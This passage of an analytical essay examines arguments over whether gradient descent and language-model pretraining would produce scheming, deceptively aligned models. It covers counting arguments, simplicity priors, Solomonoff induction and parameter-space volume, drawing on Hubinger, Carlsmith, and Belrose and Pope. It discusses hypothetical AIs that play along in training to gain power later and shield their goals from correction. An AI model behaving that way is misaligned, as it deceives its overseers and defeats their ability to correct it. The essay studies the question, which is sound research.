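They doubt that training would produce a goal slot mainly because it would be inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal must keep information that is useless for its current one, and cannot take shortcuts that work only for a particular task. A commuter needs to know one route to work, while a taxi driver who accepts any destination needs to know the whole city. A network trained for only one job should end up more like the commuter.

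Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. This is weaker evidence, because a network trained as a whole may still develop specialized parts, possibly including a goal slot.

They also argue that an explicit internal objective would not necessarily be the system's goal. For example, a hospital planner might have a language model propose N plans for an operation, use a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest estimate. This planner searches using an explicit objective, but its choice depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. If only one proposal in a billion involves blackmailing the hospital's managers into canceling surgery, and N is 1,000, the chance that the list includes such a plan is about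 one in a million.

If N is a trillion, the list will contain about a thousand blackmail plans, so the result depends on how the classifier scores them. The classifier was trained on past plans that did or did not end in lawsuits. Belrose and Pope therefore expect its most extreme scores to go to strange plans full of safe-sounding features, such as one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. More search would then produce nonsense rather than cunning plans to prevent lawsuits.

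The example supports the doubt in Hubinger and colleagues' footnote that search may not be sufficient for a coherent objective. But it relies on a classifier that judges plans by features of past plans. A planner that used a good world model to predict each plan's outcome, and then scored that outcome, should be harder to fool with talk of cleaning. People who worry about learned optimizers usually have this kind of planner in mind. Belrose and Pope concede that a real inner optimizer would not work by one round of random proposals, but they expect anything that selects for high internal scores to behave similarly.

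Finally, Belrose and Pope respond to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most such dots are flies, either aim feeds the frog equally well, so natural selection cannot favor one over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no aim that precise. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than giving them a precise aim, and the same is true of gradient descent when it trains a model.

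But a researcher can show a frog a black bead, and the frog will either snap at it or not. Belrose and Pope accept that two agents with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. They also list as an open question which learned patterns become stronger in situations unlike the training data. For a reductionist, then, uncertainty about a model's goal becomes uncertainty about its behavior on new inputs. Predicting that behavior is no easier than identifying a goal, but nobody can do it by listing the goals that might be in the goal slot.

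### Whether capable planning needs a reusable search

Millidge's argument about the resources search requires is strongest for a network with one narrow task. A base model has to predict the plans of thieves, auditors, generals and chess players. A single search process that takes a character's goals and beliefs as inputs might do this with fewer resources than separate heuristics for each kind of character.

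Marks and colleagues similarly call the simulation of personas a "meta-agency" that a model can repurpose for different goals and beliefs. They expect later training to adapt this machinery instead of building agency from scratch, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones in different vertebrates. Their evidence from inside networks shows that chatbots reuse representations of character traits from pretraining, but not that a single planning process serves every character.

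The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave another reply in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. An untrained network cannot make long-term plans, and most possible networks never could. But people who ask what a powerful AI would want have already assumed that training produced a network that can. Byrnes is right that the rarity of planners is then irrelevant. The assumption still doesn't determine how the planner represents its goal, since a network might plan well for the sorts of aims it met in training and badly for others.

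If a base model does contain a reusable search process, the prompt would supply its goal. The process would search for ways to hide the theft when the model continues the diary, and for the missing money when it continues the auditor's notes. Training would have produced a process that can take on different goals, but it would not have given that process a lasting one. For the model to have a world-outcome objective of its own, it would also need either a goal that persists across prompts or another process that uses the characters to pursue its own goal.

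Marks and colleagues describe a mild form of the latter, which they call a router. If developers trained a chatbot to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch among characters until one held the user's attention, even though no character aimed to keep users engaged. The router would be simple, and its "goal" would be easy to predict from the training. In pretraining, a comparable router would select whichever character best explained the text so far, and its goal would be a form of prediction.

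### Which arguments need a separable objective

The argument that counts possible goals requires the strongest assumptions. Counting goals makes sense only if the network has a distinct part that represents a goal and training gives that part a single lasting one. If goals only summarize behavior, one has to count behaviors instead, and Belrose and Pope argue that such a count would wrongly predict that neural networks fail to generalize.

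Comparisons of description length need nearly as much, because they assume that a short pointer can mark one concept in the model's representation of the world as the thing to pursue. If a network's aims are spread across thousands of heuristics, it has no such pointer, so there is no clear way to count the bits needed to specify its objective.

Arguments about speed require a weaker sense of "having an objective". They concern the computation a model would spend reasoning from a long-term goal to the next token, so the model has to carry out this reasoning, but its goal doesn't have to be replaceable with another. If training had turned the conclusion of this reasoning into a habit of predicting accurately, the model would avoid most of the extra computation, and there would be less reason to call it deceptive.

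Early habits can persist in any network, with or without a goal slot. In a more specific account of the order of learning, a model acquires a proxy goal early and keeps it while becoming capable enough to protect it from further training. That account does need something like a goal slot, because the goal has to stay the same while the model's abilities change.

porby's argument about the loss on every token needs no separable objective at all. It concerns which outputs training permits for each input, so it applies equally to a network that searches and to a bundle of heuristics. Experiments that find planning inside a base model bear directly on whether it searches. To show that the model has a goal of its own, they would also have to find that the goal remains when the prompt changes.

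## Counting the objectives compatible with low loss

Suppose a base model has a part that represents a goal. Only one possible goal is to predict the next token, but many others, such as making paperclips or staples, could lead the model to predict well as a means to achieving them. If training were equally likely to produce any of these goals, it would almost certainly produce one other than predicting the next token. Whether this counting argument works depends on what one counts and how much weight each item gets.

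### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger uses an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris to count models. God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants what God wants. Martin Luther wants to work out what it says and do it. Blaise Pascal would rather study mathematics, but he follows the Bible to stay out of hell. A model could likewise do well in training because it has the intended goal, because it aims at whatever its developers want, or because it is deceptively aligned, like Pascal.

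Hubinger says there is essentially one Christ, since there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are several Luthers, because several equivalent Bibles would work. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything as long as he cares about it over the long term and fears punishment.

Hubinger concludes that a Pascal probably takes fewer bits to specify. To see how a count becomes a number of bits, imagine 1,024 possible models, of which one is a Christ and 512 are Pascals. Specifying the Christ takes 10 bits, because the set must be halved ten times to leave one model, while specifying that a model is a Pascal takes only 1 bit, because one halving is enough.

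Hubinger also gives a more concrete version, in which a model consists of a world model, a procedure for optimizing and an objective. Every capable model needs roughly the same world model and procedure, so the classes differ mainly in their objectives. A Christ has to contain the whole training objective, which gets longer as the task gets more complicated, while a Pascal's objective can be as short as "gold coins" for any task. Training should therefore favor deception if the training objective is complex enough.

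Hubinger guessed that language model pretraining would not produce deceptive models, mainly because "just predict the world" is an extremely simple objective. He wasn't very confident, and added that prediction can still be quite complex.

### Strict and hazy counting

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets the argument out in premises. A schemer here is a model that does well in training in order to gain power later. "Reward" covers any feedback that training uses, so a low next-token loss counts as high reward. An "episode" is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. The strict counting argument runs as follows:

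1. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it must value gold coins within the episode, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of goals that extend beyond the episode, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve them.
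3. In this sense, there are more schemers than non-schemers that get high reward.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect gradient descent to select a schemer.

A cruder argument is that most possible goals are bad, so training will probably produce a bad one. Carlsmith compares this to saying that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. The strict argument avoids this mistake because it covers only models that training has already selected for high reward.

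Even so, Carlsmith doubts the step from the third premise to the conclusion. That step assumes every individual model is equally likely, but gradient descent might favor one class of models over another. Suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have eaten at a Mexican restaurant anyway. If we don't know what Bob likes, we might divide our probability evenly between the cuisines instead of among the restaurants.

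Training could also easily overcome a count that heavily favors schemers. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough, and a large training run may take more than a million. However, this requires something that favors the other goals, and if a schemer and an honest predictor have exactly the same loss, only inductive bias can do that.

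Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason why training won't select a schemer. The number of goals matters here, but it doesn't translate directly into a probability. A model could in principle play along because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give this much weight because it depends on one peculiar goal.

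Carlsmith calls this version "unprincipled and informal", and even suspects that it may seem persuasive partly because the people around Carlsmith take scheming seriously.

### The count for next-token prediction

For a base model, the strict argument compares one prediction objective with all the world outcomes that would give a model pursuing them a reason to predict well. Carlsmith mentions a related argument from the AI researcher Mark Xu, which is that a powerful model pursues many things as means and few as ends, so most models that pursue any given thing should be pursuing it as a means. By this argument, most models that aim at accurate prediction do so for the sake of something else.

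Xu overlooks what training selects for. Pretraining directly rewards accurate prediction, whereas most of what an agent pursues as a means was never a training target. So training could make prediction an end for a model in a way that it could not for an arbitrary instrumental goal.

The second premise is also harder to satisfy in pretraining, because a paperclip goal motivates good prediction only in a model that knows it is in training. Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 25% for scheming does not apply to base models, because it assumes a goal-directed model with situational awareness whose training includes human feedback on real-world tasks.

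The first premise has a different problem, because there may be more than one prediction objective. A predictor could track a fixed source that ends in 2022 or in any later year, and each end date gives a different objective. Proxies that match accurate prediction on every training document add more. The lists of prediction-like objectives and world outcomes are then both endless, so asking which is longer makes no sense.

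Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite, so he uses "count" loosely to mean a measure, a rule that gives each part of the space a size. The weights of a network on a real computer have only finitely many settings, so these could literally be counted, but nobody knows which settings correspond to which goals.

### The argument that networks must overfit

In their AI Optimists essay, Belrose and Pope use the same form of argument to reach a false conclusion. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A network that generalizes must implement a fairly specific function (an assignment of outputs to all possible inputs), while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalize, so by this argument gradient descent should find one that overfits.

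They illustrate the argument with an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The number of functions from problems to sums is

19,999^(100,000,000) ≈ 1.10 × 10^(430,100,828)

The training set contained 992 problems. The number of functions that answer all of these correctly is

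19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^(430,096,561)

A function picked at random from this second group has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right about any new problem. The share that would get more than half of the new problems right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero, but a calculation with logarithms puts it at roughly 1 in 10^(185,000,000). In the experiment, the network trained on 992 addition examples did generalize to new problems, which by this count should never happen.

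The argument also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can express more functions. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better.

Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. They cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks with an extra reward for failing on held-out examples. These networks got nearly perfect scores on the training set but were close to chance on a separate test set. Their weights were often close to those of an ordinarily trained network that scored 98.5% on the test set.

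The parody shows that a uniform count of functions is a very poor predictor of what training produces. Belrose and Pope go much further and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. The parody does little to support a number that low, because a model that does sums correctly only as a means of making paperclips will also get new sums right. Networks' ability to generalize to new examples of the same kind is therefore not evidence of whether accurate prediction is a model's goal or its means.

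Commenters on the essay argued over a case in which training did instill the intended goal. Researchers trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. The commenter Zack Davis pointed out that astronomically many strange rules would also fit the new episodes, but they would be more complicated than seeking the coin. Byrnes replied that scheming was far beyond this agent. The fix therefore worked against goals that led to different behavior in training, whereas a schemer would behave in training just as an agent with the intended goal would.

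### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favor some of them. This works for dice because people design them to land on each face equally often. If we described a falling die by its angle of rotation instead of its upper face, we would spread probability evenly over the angles and predict that the die often comes to rest on a corner. If we describe an event only as happening or not happening, the principle gives it a probability of 50%.

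A forum post from May 2026 makes a similar case against counting arguments in AI safety, using a paradox from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose an equilateral triangle has all three corners on a circle, and a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is drawn at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick the two ends of the chord at random, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
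- Pick a radius at random, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the center, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

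Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, and the words "at random" do not determine which to use.

The same thing happens with a model's objectives. If the candidates are one prediction objective, one data-tied proxy and 1,000 world-outcome goals, spreading probability evenly over the individual objectives gives a 99.8% chance of a world-outcome goal. Spreading it evenly over the three kinds of objective gives a chance of one third. Splitting it evenly between having a world-outcome goal and not having one gives a chance of one half.

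The post compares counting goals to drawing a map. Counting reduces complicated minds to a simpler space, which can distort proportions as badly as the Mercator projection, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. One commenter objected that under almost any way of dividing up the space, goals friendly to people would occupy a tiny share unless someone had deliberately built friendliness in. The author replied that this objection was itself a counting argument, over ways of dividing the space, and had the same weakness.

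The commenter then made the proposal more specific by asking what fraction of the weight settings that make an enormous Transformer superintelligent would also make it friendly. The author found this a more reasonable starting point but responded with an analogy from biology. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible genomes for creatures at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce legs, yet it isn't hard for a selection process to produce legs. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how training works.

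Another commenter objected that the post's reasoning would undermine probability judgments about any new situation. That would be true if we never knew anything about how an outcome came about. But training is much better specified than Bertrand's chord, because the software draws a network's starting weights from a known probability distribution. Counting weights is therefore far less arbitrary than counting goals.

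Belrose and Pope discuss, but don't accept, a more general reason to prefer weights, which comes from the philosopher Michael Huemer. He would apply the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. A network's weights explain its behavior, but it is doubtful that a separate goal does.

### Functions, programs and parameter settings

Hubinger agreed that a counting argument cannot count functions, but replied that a proper one counts programs or settings of a network's parameters, which are mostly its weights. To show the difference, Hubinger asked readers to find the wrong step in an argument about a learner that is given data points on a straight line and can either learn the line or memorize the points.

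1. There is only one way to implement the line.
2. A memorizer can do anything it likes away from the data, so there are many ways to memorize.
3. Memorizing therefore has more total weight, and the learner will memorize.

Hubinger answers that the first step is wrong, because many programs draw the same line. Adding any number of comments or other useless bits to the shortest such program gives another program that draws it.

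For example, suppose a computer reads a random string of 20 bits from the left and ignores whatever comes after the end of the program. If the program for the line takes 10 bits, the other 10 can be anything, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings produce the line. If a memorizing program takes 18 bits, only 2² = 4 strings start with it. Even 100 such programs, each computing a different function, would account for only 400 strings. A random string is therefore more likely to produce the line than any of the memorizing functions combined, even though those functions outnumber it 100 to 1.

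Each extra bit in a program halves the number of strings that contain it. Counting all strings equally therefore amounts to a simplicity prior over programs, which predicts generalization rather than overfitting.

Belrose objected that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger replied that programs were only a simple way to show the error in the parody, and that a count closer to real networks would be better.

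In a network, too, many parameter settings can compute the same function. If a layer has 10 hidden units, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to reorder them, along with their connections, without changing any output. The number of weights a function leaves free to vary matters more for the count. A function that needs exact values for only a few weights takes up more of the space of settings than one that needs exact values for nearly all of them.

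The AI researcher Alex Turner doubted that Hubinger had been counting parameter settings all along. Hubinger had said in his talk that there was essentially one Christ, but a space of continuous weights would contain infinitely many settings for the same Christ. Hubinger answered that the talk had presented the argument at a very high level. The talk also described simplicity in terms of bits, so its argument was not purely a count of functions.

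Turner's more important objection is that a repaired argument would have to estimate the volumes of parameter space that do and don't lead to scheming. This is much harder than counting functions, and researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to do it. Counting programs is easier to reason about, but Turner thinks it has even less to do with neural networks than counting functions does. Hubinger seems to be right about what to count, but nobody has been able to count it yet.

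Researchers can estimate some volumes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a method for finding the probability that randomly drawn weights would land near a given trained network and behave much as it does, and applies it to Pythia 31M, a small language model. Using this method to compare a prediction objective with a world-outcome goal would require a trained network of each kind, and it would be hard to know which was which. The method also defines a network's neighborhood by behavior, such as low loss or similar probabilities, so networks with different internal aims could fall into the same neighborhood.

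Volume is informative only if gradient descent finds roughly what random sampling would find. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared the two in binary networks, whose weights can take only two values. Gradient-based learning generalized better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. This makes volume a more plausible guide for models trained on a lot of data, although binary networks are very different from language models.

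### Carlsmith's defense of hazy counting

Belrose and Pope think the parody refutes hazy counting too, because there are also "lots of ways" for a network to overfit, and yet networks generalize. Carlsmith accepted that hazy reasoning would have given overfitting substantial weight before anyone had tried it, but did not think this unreasonable.

Carlsmith returned to the example of Bob, whose city now has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Last week Bob played golf. We would have guessed the movies from counting venues, but we learn very little about Bob's taste in food from his preference for golf. A Chinese restaurant is still a good guess for where he will eat unless we learn something about which food he likes.

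Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if the bias that prevents overfitting also works against schemers. Belrose and Pope suggest some such biases, including one toward functions whose outputs change gradually, but we would need to measure real networks to know whether these biases apply. If the bias is toward simplicity, it might even favor schemers, because their goals can be very simple.

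Carlsmith also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If we know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems sensible to give each resident a probability of about 1 in 1,000, even though the town, unlike a die, wasn't designed to make each outcome equally likely. Belrose and Pope don't give a general explanation of why assigning equal probabilities is reasonable for the town but unreasonable for AI goals.

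This is a fair defense of hazy counting as a starting point, but Carlsmith agrees that evidence about what gradient descent favors can quickly outweigh that starting point. For base models, the pretraining task itself may be one of the simplest objectives available, which already counts against the hazy counting argument. Carlsmith also assumes a superintelligent model, trained on long-horizon tasks, that is known to be pursuing some goal. With a base model, we would first have to establish that it has a goal at all.

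### Adding up the weights

In a comment on the AI Optimists essay, Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. In the counting version, the list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than a list that contains only "the goal is helpfulness". In the simplicity version, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "the goal is", whatever random bits come next determine the model's goal.

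The two descriptions agree exactly under a simplicity prior. Suppose naming a goal takes 10 bits, so there are 1,024 possible goals. A program that names a particular goal has 1/1,024 of the weight of a program that leaves the goal open, so the 1,024 programs that name a goal together have the same weight as the one that leaves it open.

We can't tell from Byrnes's point which goals are simple for a neural network. Carlsmith warns against "trivial simplicity", which treats "simple" as another word for "likely" and so makes "simpler models are more likely" true by definition. If half of the suspects are men, "the murderer is a man" is simple in this sense because it takes only one bit of evidence to establish. To learn anything about training, we need a separate measure of simplicity, such as the number of parameters a network uses to encode something.

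Davis asked what counting adds once candidates are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess close to 0.6 is very likely to be right. Another commenter answered that one can still count if one multiplies the number of candidates by the probability of each.

For objectives, this means multiplying the number of goals of a given length by 2 to the power of minus that length. Suppose that a prediction objective takes 8 bits, which gives it a weight of 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. It competes with 1,000 world-outcome goals that are all the same length:

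| Length of each outcome goal | Weight of one goal | Total weight of 1,000 goals | Total compared with prediction | Chance of an outcome goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1/65,536 | 0.0153 | 3.9 times as much | 80% |
| 18 bits | 1/262,144 | 0.0038 | About equal | 49% |
| 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0.00095 | About a quarter | 20% |

The last column assumes there are no other candidates and that they all have the same loss. At 20 bits, prediction is more likely, even though the outcome goals outnumber it a thousand to one. At 16 bits, the outcome goals together are more likely.

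In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares only the simplest objective in each class. This shortcut fails when a class has many members of about the same length, as in this example. The 16-bit prediction objective has 256 times the weight of any single outcome goal, so the shortcut favors prediction, but the outcome goals together have almost four times the weight of prediction.

Longer goals can matter as well. Suppose there are 1,000 outcome goals of 20 bits, 2,000 of 21 bits, 4,000 of 22 bits, and so on. The number of goals doubles with each extra bit while the weight of each goal halves, so the goals of each length add another quarter of prediction's weight. Together, the goals of 20 to 24 bits would outweigh prediction.

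Other adjustments favor prediction. Each variant of the prediction objective adds to prediction's total weight. If each 16-bit outcome goal needed 4 more bits to make it long-term, the outcome goals together would have about a quarter of prediction's weight instead of four times as much.

Small differences in loss could matter even more. Suppose the training text has 10 trillion tokens and a model with an outcome goal does worse by a trillionth of a bit per token. The total penalty is 10 bits. If training followed Bayes' rule exactly, this would divide the model's odds by about 1,000, though gradient descent is probably not that precise.

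The 8, 16 and 20 bits in the example are invented. Nobody has measured how many bits a real network needs to specify either kind of objective, and a four-bit difference was enough to reverse the result.

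## Which kind of simplicity gradient descent prefers

A difference of four bits was enough to reverse the comparison between prediction and goals about the world, so it matters how one measures simplicity. A rule can be simple in one sense and complicated in another. For example, a programmer can write one line of code that outputs 1 when a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, but flipping any bit of any input changes the answer, and neural networks often struggle to learn this rule from examples.

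### Program length and parameters

Carlsmith separates two notions of simplicity that could help us understand training. One of them, "re-writing simplicity", is the length of the program we would get by translating a network's algorithm into a language such as Python. Hubinger mostly uses this notion. Like Kolmogorov complexity, this length depends on the choice of language.

"Parameter simplicity" is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to run the algorithm, so measuring it doesn't require translating the algorithm into another language. Both notions differ from trivial simplicity, which is just another word for probability.

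Carlsmith finds one reason to expect a bias toward parameter simplicity especially persuasive. Suppose two base models have different objectives that lead to the same predictions, but one objective uses 1,000 fewer weights. The model with that objective can use the spare weights to store more facts, which lowers its loss. This pressure works through the loss, so it should be weak in a network with plenty of unused capacity.

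A simplicity bias could also exist before training starts, if random weights tend to produce simple functions. Most of the theory and experiments concern this possibility.

### Solomonoff's weighting and the coding bound

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an idealized predictor that prefers short programs. As in Hubinger's example of the straight line, a general-purpose computer runs random bits as its program, so any particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The probability of a text x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

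P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the shortest inputs p that make the output begin with x

An input counts as shortest here if no shorter beginning of it would already produce x. The predictor predicts the next symbol by comparing the probabilities of the possible texts that extend x.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that, under the logarithmic loss also used in pretraining, a mixture weighted this way has a total loss on any text that exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most −log₂ of that predictor's weight. If the predictor's program is 1,000 bits long, the excess is at most 1,000 bits, or a billionth of a bit per token over a trillion tokens. The bound holds because the mixture gives every text at least the predictor's weight times the predictor's probability for that text, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

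No computer can run the ideal predictor. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that always outputs whichever next bit the predictor assigned the lower probability. The predictor's loss on that sequence is at least one bit per symbol forever, even though the sequence follows a definite rule. Every real network therefore does better on some patterns by doing worse on others.

A related bound applies to networks with random weights. Let P(f) be the probability that such a network computes the function f. Then

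P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + C)

where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and C is the same for every function. This follows from the link between probability and codeword length. If a function comes up once in 1,024 draws, a 10-bit codeword is enough to pick it out for anyone who knows how the weights are drawn. The codeword plus a description of the drawing procedure is then a description of the function. A function without a short description therefore cannot be probable, though a simple one can still be rare.

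Carlsmith worries that the bound is nearly vacuous, because the same argument works for any distribution over weights. He finds experiments more persuasive when they use a practical measure of simplicity to test whether random networks favor simple functions.

### Random weights and trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual batch-by-batch form of gradient descent, favors the same functions as random sampling. They compared how often SGD found each function with how often that function would turn up if they drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data perfectly.

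In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network a million times, from different starting weights, to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. They treated each trained network's labels for 100 other images as its function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. Networks with randomly drawn weights would almost never fit all 10,000 training images, so the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical model of very wide random networks, to estimate the distribution of functions among those that would.

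The same few tens of labelings made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. The two methods' probabilities for each of these labelings were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Only about one in 10²⁵ possible labelings has three errors or fewer, so both methods very strongly favor good labelings. Since random sampling favors them about as much as SGD does, most of this preference seems to exist before training.

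*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already found a similar match on small artificial problems. Mingard and colleagues also found a looser match for a network that classified film reviews, and with variants of SGD such as Adam, long the default for large networks. But a factor of ten is about 3.3 bits, so even this good a match might be too coarse to settle a comparison that depends on four bits.

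The match alone doesn't show that simplicity makes networks generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether it does by changing the strength of the simplicity bias. Their networks computed functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured a function's complexity by how much a Lempel–Ziv method, from the same family as zip compression, could shorten its string.

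In one experiment, researchers drew a network's weights at random 100 million times. When the weights had a narrow spread, a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions roughly doubles with each bit, so the two effects canceled, and the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. With a spread eight times as wide, the simplest functions still had about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but there were so many complex functions that the network nearly always produced one of them.

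A slightly weaker bias can therefore make a large difference. If each function's probability fell by a factor of 2^0.9 per bit of complexity instead of 2, the functions of complexity 100 would together be 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

The researchers then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the correct function was simple, the weakly biased network made many more mistakes than the strongly biased one. When it was complex, both networks did poorly. Wider spreads also hurt generalization on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. This is good evidence that a simplicity bias helps networks generalize, but the bias can also favor a wrong rule. The function the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the correct one.

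Sterkenburg finds these results interesting but doubts that they reveal a universal kind of simplicity. We can describe any predictor as preferring simple things, because we can always invent a code that gives short codewords to whatever the predictor considers likely. The claim that networks prefer simplicity is therefore meaningful only once we specify the code. On this view, the 2025 experiments show that the networks' bias resembles that of a popular compression method, which is a real discovery because the bias could have been different. But the method measures regularities in a list of outputs, so it doesn't directly measure the simplicity of a goal inside a network.

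### Networks that fit the training data and fail the test

In their AI Optimists essay, Belrose and Pope also parody simplicity arguments for scheming. In the parody, an overfitted network could give the same answer to every input outside its training set. This behavior is very simple, so a simplicity bias should apparently favor overfitting.

Belrose and Pope's parody leaves out the information a program needs to recognize the training set. In their addition example, a program that adds correctly on the 992 training problems and answers zero everywhere else needs a list of those problems, which takes about 17,900 bits. Ordinary addition needs no list. A schemer wouldn't need one either if it could recognize training from its general knowledge, so the parody weakens the argument about scheming less than they suggest.

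To produce networks that overfit, *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) added misleading examples to the training set. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, the work that Belrose and Pope relied on, used a "poisoned" loss:

L = (1 − β) · (average of −log p on the training set) + β · (average of −log(1 − p) on the poison set)

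Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and β is the share of each batch from the poison set. The first term rewards right answers on the training images, and the second rewards wrong answers on other images of the same kind. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network scored 97.1% on test images and a poisoned one scored 28.2%, though both scored 100% on the training images.

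Huang and colleagues think that ordinary training avoids the poisoned solutions because they occupy so little of the space of weights. They measured how far a network's weights could move in 3,000 random directions before the loss rose above 0.1, and the distance was shorter for the poisoned networks. Small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume in many dimensions. If a network has a million weights and one region is 1% wider than another in every direction, the wider region has about 10^4,321 times the volume.

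Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that poisoned networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also occupy smaller regions. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images also fits any 600 of them. If we compute the loss on only those 600, this network occupies a much smaller region than one trained on the 600 alone, even though it does far better on new images. Training on only 600 images doesn't find it. Gradient descent tends to find solutions that occupy large regions, and these need not be the ones that generalize best. More data helps by shrinking the large regions around solutions that generalize poorly faster than the regions around those that generalize well.

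This pattern did not hold on two other tasks, one of them modular arithmetic, where the networks that training found occupied smaller regions than networks trained on more data. The volume estimates are also rough, because Fan and colleagues averaged over 500 random directions and the longest one dominates the average.

These results help explain why a base model predicts new text well. They are weaker evidence about its objective, because more training text rules out only the solutions that predict it worse.

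### Volume and compression in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume of good solutions shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings remain nearly as good as the best one. Here are three toy networks with two weights, each between −1 and 1:

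| Loss above the minimum | Share of settings within 0.0001 of the minimum | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.008% | 1 |
| w₁², so w₂ has no effect | 1% | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴, so w₂ has no effect | 10% | 1/4 |

All three have the same number of weights, so a parameter count doesn't distinguish them, but the second needs only one weight to be accurate, and the third needs only one to be roughly right. Researchers estimate a real network's local learning coefficient by adding noise to the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises.

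The learning coefficient is also related to description length. Suppose we want to send someone a text by first sending a model and then using it to compress the text. If the text has n tokens, an error of 1/n bits per token adds only one bit in total, so there is little point in specifying the weights more precisely than this error requires. Specifying a region of volume V takes about −log₂ V bits, which here is about λ · log₂ n. For a trillion tokens, reducing λ by 1 saves about 40 bits.

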